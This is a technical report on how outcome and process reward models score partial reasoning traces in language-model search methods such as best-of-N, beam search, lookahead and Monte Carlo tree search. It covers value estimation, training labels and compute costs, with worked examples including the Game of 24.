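# Outcome and process reward models as evaluators of partial reasoning in language-model search

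## Background: partial reasoning, search and two meanings of horizon

Language models usually answer hard questions in mathematics or programming by writing intermediate steps before the answer. The sequence of steps is a trace, and the question plus the steps of an unfinished trace is a prefix. A model can write a single trace, or it can write several alternatives for a second trained model, the evaluator, to score. Only the alternatives with the best scores are then continued or returned. This procedure is a search. It can compare finished traces (best-of-N sampling), keep a few prefixes at each step (beam search) or build a tree of prefixes (Monte Carlo tree search).

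Most evaluators are either outcome reward models (ORMs), which learn only from whether final answers were right, or process reward models (PRMs), which learn to score each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two on grade-school word problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison on harder mathematics with far more human labels. PRMs are still widely used, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them "a central component" of test-time scaling, the practice of spending more computation while a model answers. How far ahead a search plans with either kind of evaluator depends on what the score predicts. The terms for describing this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning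 about choosing actions to gain later reward.

### Reasoning as a decision process

Reinforcement learning describes such a task as a Markov decision process. An agent in a given state picks an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* adds the condition that the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. Written reasoning trivially meets this condition because the state is the entire text so far.

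Let $x$ be the question and $z_1, z_2, \dots$ the steps. The state after $t$ steps is the prefix $s_t = (x, z_1, \dots, z_t)$, and the action $a_t$ is the next step, $z_{t+1}$. Appending the action to the state gives the new state, $s_{t+1} = s_t \oplus a_t$. Appending is deterministic, so the only randomness comes from the base policy $\pi$, the language model that proposes the steps, which assigns a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ to each possible next step. Uesato and colleagues used this setup. Other work, including *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) and *Hista and Numca* (2026), treats a single token (a word or fragment of a word) as the action, but the structure is the same.

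The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ is 1 if the step $a_t$ finishes the trace with the right answer, and 0 otherwise. A trace that reaches the right answer through faulty steps therefore earns full reward, which Lightman and colleagues count as a grading error. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) grants the 1 only if the intermediate steps are also valid, and checking those steps requires more than an answer key.

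The return is the sum of the rewards from some point to the end of the trace. A discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma\, r(s_{t+1},a_{t+1}) + \gamma^2\, r(s_{t+2},a_{t+2}) + \dots$$

The value of a prefix is the return one should expect if the policy $\pi$ writes the rest. The action value is the return one should expect if some particular step $a$ comes next and $\pi$ takes over after that:

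$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,].$$

Both expressions simplify for written reasoning. With $\gamma = 1$, meaning no discount, the return is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average return is the probability of a right answer. The value of a prefix is therefore the probability that the policy will reach the right answer from there, as Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) point out in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning*. The action value of a step that does not end the trace is the value of the longer prefix, $Q^\pi(s,a) = V^\pi(s \oplus a)$, so a model that can score prefixes can also score candidate steps.

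Setting $\gamma = 1$ is common but not universal. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses discount factors between 0.95 and 1 and gives a wrong answer a reward of −1 instead of 0. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a guaranteed success ten steps away has a value of about 0.60.

When a prefix's value is defined as the average outcome of its continuations, it depends on the policy that generates them. A prefix that a weak model completes correctly once in fifty attempts has a value of 0.02 for that model, and perhaps 0.9 for a stronger one. Cinquin and colleagues avoid this dependence by using the best continuation instead of the average. They set $v(s) = r(s) + \max_a v(s \oplus a)$, where $r(s)$ is the reward for a trace that ends at $s$. This value is 1 if any continuation succeeds, so the prefix above scores 1 for both models. Both definitions assign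 0 to dead ends, but their values can differ widely for all other prefixes.

### Outcome and process reward models

An ORM and a PRM can differ only in their training labels. In the set-up of Uesato and colleagues, both are language models that predict a "correct" or "incorrect" token after every step. The ORM is trained to predict at each step whether the final answer is correct, while the PRM is trained to predict whether the steps so far are correct, according to human annotators. Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM in much the same way. To rank whole solutions, they multiplied the PRM's step probabilities to estimate the chance that every step is correct. From their ORM, they used only the prediction at the last token.

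Researchers disagree about whether an ORM should score a prefix. Besta and colleagues define an ORM as estimating the probability that the final answer is correct given the complete trace. They call it ill-suited to intermediate steps, partly because a later mistake gives correct earlier steps a bad label. Yu and colleagues hold that copying the outcome label onto every prefix trains a model to estimate value. Much of the disagreement is about what the label should measure. A 0 caused by a mistake in step seven is an error in the data if the label should measure whether step three is valid, but it is an accurate observation if the label should measure how often solutions that begin with the same steps succeed.

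The name "process reward model" (PRM) is even less informative about what an evaluator predicts, so one has to check its training labels. Some PRMs learn from step-correctness labels, which mark whether a step is valid given what came before it. Others learn from rollout labels, which come from completing a prefix several times and checking the answers. In Math-Shepherd, a well-known rollout method described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a completing model samples $N$ continuations of the prefix, and the step's label is the fraction that reach the reference answer. This fraction estimates value for the completing model, but the evaluator trained on it is still called a PRM. Besta and colleagues propose the name "outcome-driven process-based reward model" for such hybrids. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) uses ORM and PRM for two ways of learning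 a reward model and allows that neither needs data gathered under the matching kind of supervision.

The word "reward" can also mislead. In the strict reinforcement learning sense, a reward model predicts the immediate reward for a step. Besta and colleagues observe that when only finished traces receive a reward, the correct prediction for every earlier step is 0. Such a model would be useless for choosing among prefixes. In practice, PRMs instead score the validity of a step or estimate later success.

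### What a depth-limited planner maximises

A planner that can afford to look only $d$ steps ahead needs some way to judge the place where it stops. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, give the standard form in work on robot control. The planner chooses the sequence of actions $a_0, \dots, a_{d-1}$ that maximises

$$J_d = \mathbb{E}\left[\ \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \gamma^k\, r(s_k, a_k) \;+\; \gamma^d\, \hat V(s_d)\ \right].$$

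The sum adds up the expected rewards over the $d$ steps that the planner searches. The last term is an estimate $\hat V$ of all later reward, discounted for the delay. The state $s_d$ where the planner stops is called the leaf.

For a robot, the expectation runs over a learned model of how the world responds to each action, and errors in that model accumulate with depth. Written reasoning has no such problem, because the consequence of appending a step is the longer text and nothing else. Once the steps are fixed, the expectation has nothing left to average over. Now suppose that the trace is still unfinished after $d$ steps. Every reward in the sum is 0, and

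$$J_d = \gamma^d\, \hat V(s_d).$$

If all the leaves lie at the same depth, the factor $\gamma^d$ is the same for each and cannot change their order, so the ranking of unfinished leaves depends only on the evaluator's scores. A trace that finishes within $d$ steps should contribute its real reward, but the answer key is unavailable during an actual search, as Cinquin and colleagues note, so the search must use the evaluator's score there too.

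Sikchi and colleagues treat a fixed-horizon planner without the last term, the leaf estimate, as the special case $\hat V = 0$, and remark that such planners cannot account for long-term reward. For a robot that earns a little reward at every moment, the resulting plan is short-sighted. The problem is worse for a language model in the middle of a proof, because all unfinished leaves score exactly 0 and the planner cannot rank them.

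The literature uses the word "horizon" for two different lengths in the formula. Sikchi and colleagues mean the number of steps the planner itself works through. Yu and colleagues credit value models with a "longer-horizon perspective", meaning that the score refers to events beyond the text written so far. This report calls the first length search depth and the second evaluator horizon. Search depth, $d$, is the number of steps the search writes out before it relies on the score. Evaluator horizon is the distance from the end of the scored prefix to the events the score is trained to predict. It is zero for an evaluator that judges only whether the written steps are valid, and it extends to the end of the trace for one that estimates the chance of a correct final answer.

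### Two opening moves in the Game of 24

The Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, shows the difference. The player must make 24 from four given numbers, using each number once and combining them by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Each step replaces two numbers with the result of one operation, so every game takes three steps.

Suppose the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. One possible first step is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10, and (10 − 4) × 4 = 24. Another is 4 + 9 = 13, which is just as correct but leaves 10, 13 and 13. There are at most 108 ordered ways to combine those three numbers, and none gives 24.

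If a search scores prefixes after writing one step, its search depth is $d = 1$. An evaluator that checks correctness gives both prefixes full marks, so the search has no basis for choosing between them. An evaluator that predicts success gives the dead end 0 regardless of which policy finishes the game, and gives the other prefix that policy's probability of finding the last two steps. The search depth is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the evaluator horizon, which is zero steps for the first evaluator and two for the second.

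Searching deeper can make up for a missing horizon, but it takes more computation. A search that writes out all three steps can compare the results with 24 directly and needs no forecast. This takes little computation in this game because there are at most 36 options for the first step, 18 for the second and 6 for the third, or 3,888 sequences in all. Steps in ordinary language can't be listed so briefly, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with depth, which is why planners use a leaf estimate.

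Real labels do not fit the example exactly. Uesato and colleagues told their annotators to mark the first major mistake, and their definition covered steps after which "it would no longer be possible to reach the correct solution" without undoing them. Under that rule 4 + 9 = 13 is a mistake, and a PRM trained on such labels would separate the two openings. Lightman and colleagues allowed a neutral label for, among other things, a poor suggestion that is technically still valid, and left open whether to count it as good or bad at test time. Yu and colleagues, who argue for outcome labels, concede that annotators could also judge whether a step is helpful, but expect this to require more labour. Human labels for "correctness" can therefore reflect some foresight, depending on what the instructions ask for and how far ahead the annotators manage to see.

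With an ideal evaluator, even a shallow search takes the rest of the trace into account, although beam search commits after every step and the evaluator reads only existing text. Suppose the evaluator returned $V^\pi$ exactly, with no discount. The value of a prefix is the average of the values one step later, weighted by how likely the policy is to take each step, so the best of those values is at least as high as the current one. A search that always moves to the best next prefix therefore never lowers its probability of success. Since a finished trace has a value of either 1 or 0, a search that starts anywhere above 0 must end at 1, provided that traces have a maximum length and the search can compare every next step the policy might take. Cinquin and colleagues likewise conclude that, for their best-continuation value, a greedy one-step search is optimal if the ranking is correct, though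 nobody can enumerate all the next steps.

No trained evaluator is exact, and many are not trained to estimate value at all. How far ahead a one-step search effectively plans therefore depends on which events the evaluator's training labels recorded, which model completed the prefixes during labelling, and how reliable the score remains when the answer is still many steps away.

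## How best-of-N, beam search and tree search use the score

A score needs to predict how an unfinished prefix will turn out only if the search uses it to decide what to do with that prefix. Best-of-N sampling never uses scores this way, beam search does so after every step, and Monte Carlo tree search can work either way. The algorithms also differ in whether they can recover from a bad decision and in how much text the base policy generates before the evaluator scores it.

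### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the base policy writes $N$ complete traces independently, the evaluator scores them, and the procedure returns the answer from the highest-scoring trace. The evaluator has to tell right answers from wrong ones without an answer key, but it does not have to predict how a trace will continue, because every trace is already complete.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a weighted version of best-of-N, which adds up the scores of all traces with the same answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Suppose three traces give the answer 12 with a score of 0.4 each, and a fourth gives 15 with a score of 0.9. Plain best-of-N returns 15, while the weighted version returns 12 because the scores for 12 total 1.2. Weighting reduces the influence of a single overrated trace, but it also puts correct answers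 at a disadvantage when the base policy seldom reaches them.

### Turning step scores into one score

A PRM scores every step, but best-of-N needs one number per trace. For a trace with step scores of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36, the minimum is 0.5, the last score is 0.9 and the sum is 2.2. Which of these makes sense depends on what the scores mean.

Suppose each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that all the steps before it are correct. By the chain rule of probability,

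$$P(\text{all three steps correct}) = 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.36.$$

The product is then the right way to combine the step scores, because it gives the doubtful first step its full weight, and a sound third step does not repair the first.

Now suppose the scores are forecasts of a correct final answer. All three then estimate the probability of the same event, each from a longer prefix. The 0.9 is based on the same steps as the 0.5, plus two more, so it replaces the earlier forecasts. Multiplying the three would count the same uncertainty three times, and the product, 0.36, would not be the probability of any event.

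Taking the minimum gives a trace the score of its lowest-scoring step. The result is close to the product when one step is much more doubtful than the rest. For example, scores of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.99 have a minimum of 0.5 and a product of 0.49. If the step scores are forecasts of eventual success, the minimum penalises a trace for having once looked unpromising, even if later steps resolved the difficulty.

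Summing the step scores treats them as rewards, which suits scores that measure what each step contributes. Probabilities are never negative, so summing them favours longer traces. For example, a trace of twenty steps that each score 0.98 has a much higher sum than a trace of five steps that each score 0.95 (19.6 against 4.75), but a lower product (0.67 against 0.77). The minimum and the last score also favour the long trace, but only because its steps have higher scores.

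Snell and colleagues trained their PRM on rollout labels and found that using the last score worked best. They attribute the difference from earlier work, which had preferred the minimum, to the labels, and this fits the reasoning above. Under the last-score rule, a PRM works like an ORM at selection time. The choice of rule may matter less in practice than in theory, since only the sum and the maximum did clearly worse among the six rules that Cinquin and colleagues tried.

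Classical search theory distinguishes the cost of the path so far, $g$, from the estimated cost still to come, $h$. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (2026) attaches values with these names to each node of a language model's search tree. Step-correctness scores resemble $g$, and forecasts resemble $h$. The match is imperfect because *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines $h$ by the lowest-cost path to the goal, whereas $V^\pi$ averages over all the paths the policy might take.

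### Beam search

Beam search starts using scores much earlier than best-of-N does. In Snell et al.'s version, the base policy writes $N$ alternatives for the first step, and the evaluator scores them. The search keeps the best $N/M$ and deletes the rest. The policy then writes $M$ continuations of each remaining prefix, which restores the total to $N$. This cycle repeats until the traces end or the search reaches 40 rounds, and weighted best-of-N then picks the final answer. With $N = 16$ and $M = 4$, each round keeps four prefixes and deletes twelve.

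Beam search cannot recover a deleted prefix, so the scores that decide deletions need to predict which prefixes can still lead to the right answer. If the only such prefix is scored too low and deleted, the search can no longer reach that answer. Scoring a prefix too high does less harm, because later rounds can still drop it, provided that overrated prefixes have not filled the beam.

The first deletion requires the evaluator to predict furthest ahead. In a ten-step trace, for example, nine steps are still unwritten. This deletion can also be the most important. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) found that around 60% of GPT-4's ordinary step-by-step samples on the Game of 24 had already failed after the first step.

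Diverse Verifier Tree Search, which *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) describes, keeps similar prefixes from displacing the others by splitting the search into $N/M$ subtrees and running beam search separately in each. If an opening is scored too high, its continuations can then fill only its own subtree rather than the whole beam.

Depth-first search, which Yao and colleagues used for small crosswords, follows the most promising prefix first and returns to an earlier one when the score falls too low. It can undo earlier choices but never reopens a pruned branch. The evaluator, GPT-4, sometimes marked words in solved grids as impossible. For example, it mistook "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling.

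Another remedy is to have the evaluator make fewer predictions from partial responses. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) introduces an algorithm that varies how much text the policy writes between evaluator calls, with ordinary beam search and best-of-N as special cases. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a beam search that prunes by the language model's own token probabilities, estimated from sampled continuations, and applies the external reward model only to complete responses. The reward model then doesn't have to predict how a partial response will turn out, but the pruning relies on the language model's probabilities, and a likely continuation can still be wrong.

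### Lookahead search

In Snell and colleagues' version of lookahead search, the policy extends each candidate by up to $k$ further steps, stopping early if the trace ends. The evaluator scores the end of the extension, and the search uses that score to rank the original candidate. Beam search is the case $k = 0$, so lookahead raises the search depth from 1 to $k+1$. With $k = 3$, when the search chooses the first step of a ten-step trace, the evaluator has to predict over six remaining steps instead of nine.

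The extension follows only one path. Snell and colleagues wrote it at temperature 0, which means always taking the most probable next token, to keep randomness out of the score. Suppose that after some prefix the policy writes step A with probability 0.6 and step B with probability 0.4, and that the values after these steps are 0.2 and 0.9. The value of the prefix is

$$0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.48.$$

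If the policy writes A at temperature 0, a one-step lookahead returns 0.2, even with an exact evaluator. Scoring the prefix directly would give 0.48. Snell and colleagues expect a larger $k$ to improve the estimates when the PRM is accurate. The example suggests that it does so only when the evaluator gains more accuracy from being closer to the answer than the search loses by following a single path.

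### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the whole tree and returns to different parts of it as its estimates change. Hao, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model*, built a system called RAP (Reasoning via Planning) around the standard version. Each iteration has four phases:

1. Selection: starting from the question, the search moves down the tree one step at a time until it reaches a leaf.
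2. Expansion: the policy writes several possible next steps, which become new nodes.
3. Evaluation: the search estimates how good the new prefix is.
4. Back-up: the search uses the result to update its estimate for every step on the path back to the question.

During selection, the search chooses the step

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[\ \hat Q(s,a) + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}}\ \right].$$

Here $\hat Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate for taking step $a$ from prefix $s$, $n(s)$ counts the visits to the prefix, and $n(s,a)$ counts the visits that went on to step $a$. The second term is a bonus for steps the search has rarely tried, and the constant $w$ sets its size. Because the formula divides by $n(s,a)$, the implementations in *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) apply it only after the search has visited every child of the prefix.

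Suppose the search has visited a prefix ten times, taking one step eight times and another twice, and estimates their values at 0.7 and 0.5. With $w = 1$, the totals are 1.24 and 1.57, so the search takes the second step next. With $w = 0.2$, they are 0.81 and 0.71, so it takes the first.

An inaccurate score is therefore easier to recover from in tree search than in beam search. A low score steers the search away from a step, but the bonus for that step grows as visits to its parent accumulate, so the search eventually returns to it. The search may run out of rollouts first. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives 16 to 128 rollouts as typical for mathematics and logic, which is few for a tree with many branches at every level.

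Snell and colleagues doubt that the exploration bonus is useful. They argue that exploration mainly helps a system learn a value function, and that a search with a frozen PRM should exploit what the PRM has already learned. This argument is strongest when the PRM is accurate. If its errors vary from one prefix to the next, visiting several leaves below a step may average some of them out.

The back-up rule determines which value the tree estimates. Averaging the results below a step estimates how well the search's continuations do on the whole. Taking the maximum estimates how well the best one does, which is closer to the best-continuation value of Cinquin and colleagues. In the 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues associate averages and sums with mathematics and the maximum with code, where running tests checks answers reliably. With a less reliable evaluator, the maximum can carry a single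 leaf's inflated score to the top of the tree.

### Scoring the leaf or finishing the trace

In the evaluation phase, the evaluator can score the leaf as it stands, which requires it to forecast the rest of the trace. Alternatively, the policy can complete the trace (a full rollout) and the evaluator can score the finished answer. The evaluator then no longer needs a forecast, but it may still misjudge the answer.

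A leaf score can be systematically wrong, and scoring the same prefix again with a fixed evaluator repeats the mistake. A rollout, by contrast, is a random sample. If the policy succeeds from a prefix half the time, one perfectly graded rollout returns either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 around the true value. Averaging sixteen rollouts reduces this to 0.125 but takes sixteen times the computation. *MASTER* (2025) similarly questions whether the single simulation that RAP runs to save computation can approximate the real reward.

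Tree of Thoughts (2023) uses a language model as the evaluator without training it further for that role. For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to label each prefix "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", sampled three such judgements per prefix, and kept the best five prefixes at each step. The prompt encourages a few quick attempts at finishing, such as noticing that 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, so the evaluator can do a short lookahead in its own text before judging the prefix.

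RAP relies mostly on search to estimate how a reasoning step will affect later ones. One of its rewards is the probability that the model answers "Yes" to the question "Is this reasoning step correct?", which concerns only what the model has already written. RAP then simulates the trace to its end and credits each step with the rewards of the steps after it. At every simulated step, it generates several candidates and takes the one with the highest immediate reward. The resulting estimates therefore depend on this selection and may not accurately predict what the base policy would do without it.

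Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, trained a value function to score leaves directly in their system, TS-LLM. Their main variant, MCTS-α, runs several simulations from the current prefix, backs up the leaf values, then chooses a next step, favouring those it visited most. It cannot undo that choice. A second variant, MCTS-Rollout, starts every simulation from the original question. Despite the name, it also backs up learned values from unfinished prefixes.

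Feng and colleagues contrast TS-LLM's tree depth of 64 with 10 for Tree of Thoughts and 7 for RAP, but these depths count different units. The depth of 64 comes from a task in which each node adds one token, while each of the ten levels in Tree of Thoughts fills in a crossword word. Among TS-LLM's tasks with larger steps, chess endgames had the deepest tree, with a limit of 50.

### What foresight costs

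Looking further ahead before scoring a step leaves the evaluator less to predict but requires the generator to write more tokens. To judge a candidate first step in a ten-step trace, beam search generates no further steps, lookahead with $k = 3$ generates three more, and a full rollout generates the remaining nine.

The table compares the computation required for traces of $T$ steps. $N$ is the number of candidates, $I$ the number of tree-search iterations and $m$ the number of new steps per expansion. Each evaluator call scores one prefix or trace. The example assumes $T = 10$, 50 tokens per step, $N = I = 16$, $m = 4$ and $k = 3$. In the last row, the policy writes a single continuation to complete one new prefix per iteration.

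| Algorithm | Text the evaluator scores | Steps written | Evaluator calls | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Finished traces | $NT$ | $N$ | 8,000 tokens, 16 calls |
| Beam search | Prefixes after each step | $NT$ | $NT$ | 8,000 tokens, 160 calls |
| Lookahead search | Prefixes extended by $k$ steps | At most $NT(k+1)$ | $NT$ | At most 32,000 tokens, 160 calls |
| Tree search, leaf scoring | New leaves | $Im$ | $Im$ | 3,200 tokens, 64 calls |
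| Tree search, full rollouts | Finished traces | At most $I(m+T-1)$ | $I$ | At most 10,400 tokens, 16 calls |

The low figure for leaf scoring is a little misleading, because sixteen iterations may not produce any finished traces. The last row understates the computation RAP's rollouts need, because RAP generates and scores several candidates at each simulated step.

Published comparisons do not always count the same things. Snell and colleagues measure compute in sampled answers, so beam search and best-of-N count equally for the same $N$, and lookahead counts $k+1$ times as much. A budget of 256 samples therefore allows only 64 candidates with three-step lookahead. This measure leaves out evaluator calls, and beam search makes ten times as many of these as best-of-N in the example. Scoring a step usually takes less compute than generating it, but leaving out evaluator calls still favours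 beam search, especially when the evaluator is as large as the base policy. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* excludes lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search on the grounds that sampling several steps ahead is inefficient.

Feng and colleagues counted generated tokens instead of answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, a single trace took 98 tokens on average. A greedy search over at most six candidates per step took 485, MCTS-α took 561 and MCTS-Rollout took about 3,400. Counting answers would treat these methods as equal, because each returns only one.

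A prompted evaluator complicates the accounting further because it writes its judgements as text. Yao and colleagues report 5,500 generated tokens per Game of 24 puzzle for Tree of Thoughts, against 6,700 for a hundred ordinary step-by-step attempts. They also list a higher price for Tree of Thoughts, $0.74 against $0.47, which is hard to reconcile with its lower counts of generated and prompt tokens.

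### The present range of designs

Many later systems combine these parts in new ways, and some no longer run a separate search. Besta and colleagues distinguish explicit reasoning models, which run a search outside the language model, from implicit ones, whose training has built the reasoning into the weights. Leaf evaluation, as used here, is part of explicit models.

Explicit searches differ even in what a node contains, according to the 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues. In some systems a node is a prefix, as in the algorithms above. In others, such as LLaMA-Berry, every node is a complete solution and each branch is an attempt to rewrite it. The evaluator can then always score a complete answer, but choosing which solution to revise still requires some prediction of how the revision will turn out, since a wrong solution may be one correction away from a right one.

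Other systems combine several evaluators. AlphaLLM, in the survey's notation, scores a node as

$$Q = \beta_1 V + \beta_2 R^{\text{PRM}} + \beta_3 R^{\text{ORM}},$$

a weighted sum of a value estimate, a process reward and an outcome reward. Such a score has no single evaluator horizon: the weights $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ determine how much of it concerns the steps already written and how much concerns the eventual answer.

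## Theory: what each kind of training label makes a score predict

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained an evaluator with labels based only on final answers. They fine-tuned a language model on the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K, used it to generate 100 solutions to each, and labeled a solution correct if it ended in the right answer. They then trained a second language model, the evaluator, to predict this label after every token of a solution. All the tokens in a solution had the same label, so a 100-token solution that ended in the right answer supplied 100 training examples with the label 1, including one for its first token.

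Cobbe and colleagues compared an evaluator that makes a prediction after every token, starting before any reasoning has gone right or wrong, with one that makes a single prediction after the last token. The token-by-token version learned more slowly but eventually performed better, while the other soon began to overfit. They suggest that the extra predictions encourage the network to evaluate the reasoning throughout instead of memorising answers. They also liken the token-by-token evaluator to a "token-level value function", although they used it only to rank finished solutions.

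### Why copied outcome labels estimate value

Yu and colleagues supplied the derivation behind that comparison. Take one question and $n$ traces that a policy $\pi$ has written for it. Let $y_i$ be 1 if trace $i$ ends in the right answer and 0 otherwise, let $m_i$ be its number of steps, and let $s_{i,t}$ be the prefix that contains its first $t$ steps. With the outcome label copied onto every prefix, the squared error of an evaluator $f$ is

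$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{m_i}\bigl(f(s_{i,t}) - y_i\bigr)^2.$$

Now pick one prefix $x$ and call its score $v$. Only the traces that begin with $x$ contribute terms that contain $v$. If there are $n_x$ such traces and $k_x$ of them end in the right answer, those terms add up (leaving out the factor $1/n$) to

$$k_x (v-1)^2 + (n_x - k_x)\,v^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $v = k_x / n_x$, the average label of the traces that share the prefix. Suppose 40 traces open with the same step and 10 of them end in the right answer. A score of 0.25 for that prefix gives a total squared error of 7.5, compared with 10 for a score of 0 or 0.5 and 30 for a score of 1.

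The 40 traces are also 40 independent samples of how $\pi$ continues from that opening. As the number of traces grows, the fraction that succeed approaches the probability that $\pi$ reaches the right answer from that opening, which is $V^\pi(x)$ with a discount factor of 1. A score trained on many such labels estimates this probability because the same opening is labeled 1 in some traces and 0 in others, and the best single score for it is the average.

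The argument also holds for cross-entropy, the other common loss for such models, because the same scores minimize both losses. Cobbe and colleagues found that switching from squared error to cross-entropy made a negligible difference.

How the traces were sampled matters more. The average label estimates the value for $\pi$ only if the training set contains right and wrong traces in the proportions $\pi$ generates them. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.5, and the training set keeps every wrong trace but only one right trace in ten. The average label falls to $0.05/0.55 \approx 0.09$, and an evaluator that fits it perfectly will score the prefix far too low.

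Lightman and colleagues faced this problem with PRM800K, their set of 800,000 human step labels. They had deliberately shown annotators convincing wrong solutions, so only about 14% of the solutions in the set end in the right answer. They considered these solutions unsuitable as the only training data for an ORM, so they trained theirs on 100 unselected samples per problem instead.

### Prefixes that occur only once

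The derivation needs several traces to share a prefix, but long prefixes almost never recur. Suppose the policy has ten equally likely ways to write each step. Among 100 traces, about ten share any given first step, but only about one contains any given pair of first and second steps. By the third step, nearly every prefix is unique. Real steps vary in wording as well as content, so traces usually diverge even earlier.

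For a prefix that occurs once, the average label is the outcome of that one trace, 0 or 1. Yu and colleagues assume an evaluator that fits the average label of every training prefix, and they note that the precision of the estimate "depends on the sampling". On long prefixes, such an evaluator would have memorised the outcomes of individual traces, so its scores there would not be useful estimates of value. The derivation also does not determine how the evaluator would score a new prefix.

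What makes outcome training work in practice must therefore be generalisation, the network's tendency to give similar scores to similar prefixes. Suppose the network responds to a prefix only through certain features $\varphi(s)$, such as which quantities the trace has computed and how they relate to the question. The score that minimises the expected squared error is then an average over all prefixes with those features:

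$$f(s) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,V^\pi(s') \mid \varphi(s') = \varphi(s)\,\bigr].$$

This average is useful if the features capture what matters for success. If they don't reflect an arithmetic error, a sound prefix with a value of 0.8 and a faulty one with a value of 0.1 receive the same score, which is 0.45 when both are equally common. The score then can't help a search choose between them, even though it is correct on average.

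Cobbe and colleagues' results suggest that the evaluator's main weakness is generalisation. Their evaluator did not help when trained on few problems, which they attributed to overfitting. They also found that a large generator with a small evaluator did much better than a small generator with a large evaluator, and inferred that the evaluator may often rely on fairly coarse heuristics.

They also coloured the tokens of five hand-picked solutions by score. In one, the score starts out uncertain and rises as a correct solution unfolds, and in another it falls until a clear mistake appears. Value should behave this way, since it equals the policy's success rate on the question before the first step and moves to 1 or 0 as the outcome is settled. But five chosen examples cannot show how accurate the scores are early in a trace.

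Outcome labels are also an inefficient way to learn about early steps. Lightman and colleagues describe this as a credit assignment problem, because the evaluator must infer where a solution went wrong from a label that covers only the final answer. On hard problems most solutions contain an error somewhere, so one more wrong outcome adds little information. The derivation describes the score that outcome training approaches with enough varied data, but a trained network's score may still be far from it.

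### Labels for valid steps

An evaluator trained on human step labels also learns an average, in this case of annotators' judgments. If annotators mark each step 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, the best score is the probability that an annotator would mark the step correct, given the text up to that point. Unlike value, this probability does not depend on the policy that would write the continuation, because it concerns only the text already written.

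Some labeling instructions explicitly rule out foresight. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a PRM for several subjects besides mathematics, defines a good step as correct, verifiable, appropriate and insightful. A step that leads in the wrong direction still counts as good if it is a logical approach. Under this rule, 4 + 9 = 13 could count as a good first step in the Game of 24, even though it makes 24 unreachable.

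Formal proof checkers give a stricter version of the same kind of label. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs each step of a written proof with a line in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs, and labels the step "incorrect" if Lean cannot process the line. In one example, a mathematically sound step uses the fact that $x-y$ divides $x^m-y^m$, but it is labeled "incorrect" because the Lean version cites the relevant theorem in a form that the library does not accept. The evaluator horizon is zero here too, but the label depends on the translation as well as the step.

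The meaning of "incorrect" also varies. *LeanPRM* marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in written solutions, counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* attributes most of its evaluator's shortfall on ProcessBench to this difference but does not test this explanation directly. Across three checkpoints from one training run, the number of solutions in which the evaluator flagged an error too early by ProcessBench's standard rose from 158 to 236 to 379. This increase is consistent with the evaluator learning the stricter convention more thoroughly, but the evaluator could also be getting worse.

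Labeling schemes also differ in how they treat the steps after the first error. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a scheme that labels them all incorrect, even those that follow correctly from the faulty step. Each label then describes the whole prefix, so a score near 0 means that there is an error at or before that step. Lightman and colleagues did not have to label these later steps because they ended the annotation at the first incorrect one.

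### Labels for steps that are also useful

A step label can reflect progress toward a conclusion without sampled continuations if it requires the step to be useful as well as valid. Creswell and Shanahan (2022), in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, trained an evaluator on such labels to guide a beam search over logical deductions. Each problem came with a set of statements and a reference proof. A step counted as correct only if it was logically valid and lay on the shortest path to the conclusion. A valid inference from irrelevant statements therefore counted as incorrect, a distinction needed to choose among several valid steps during search.

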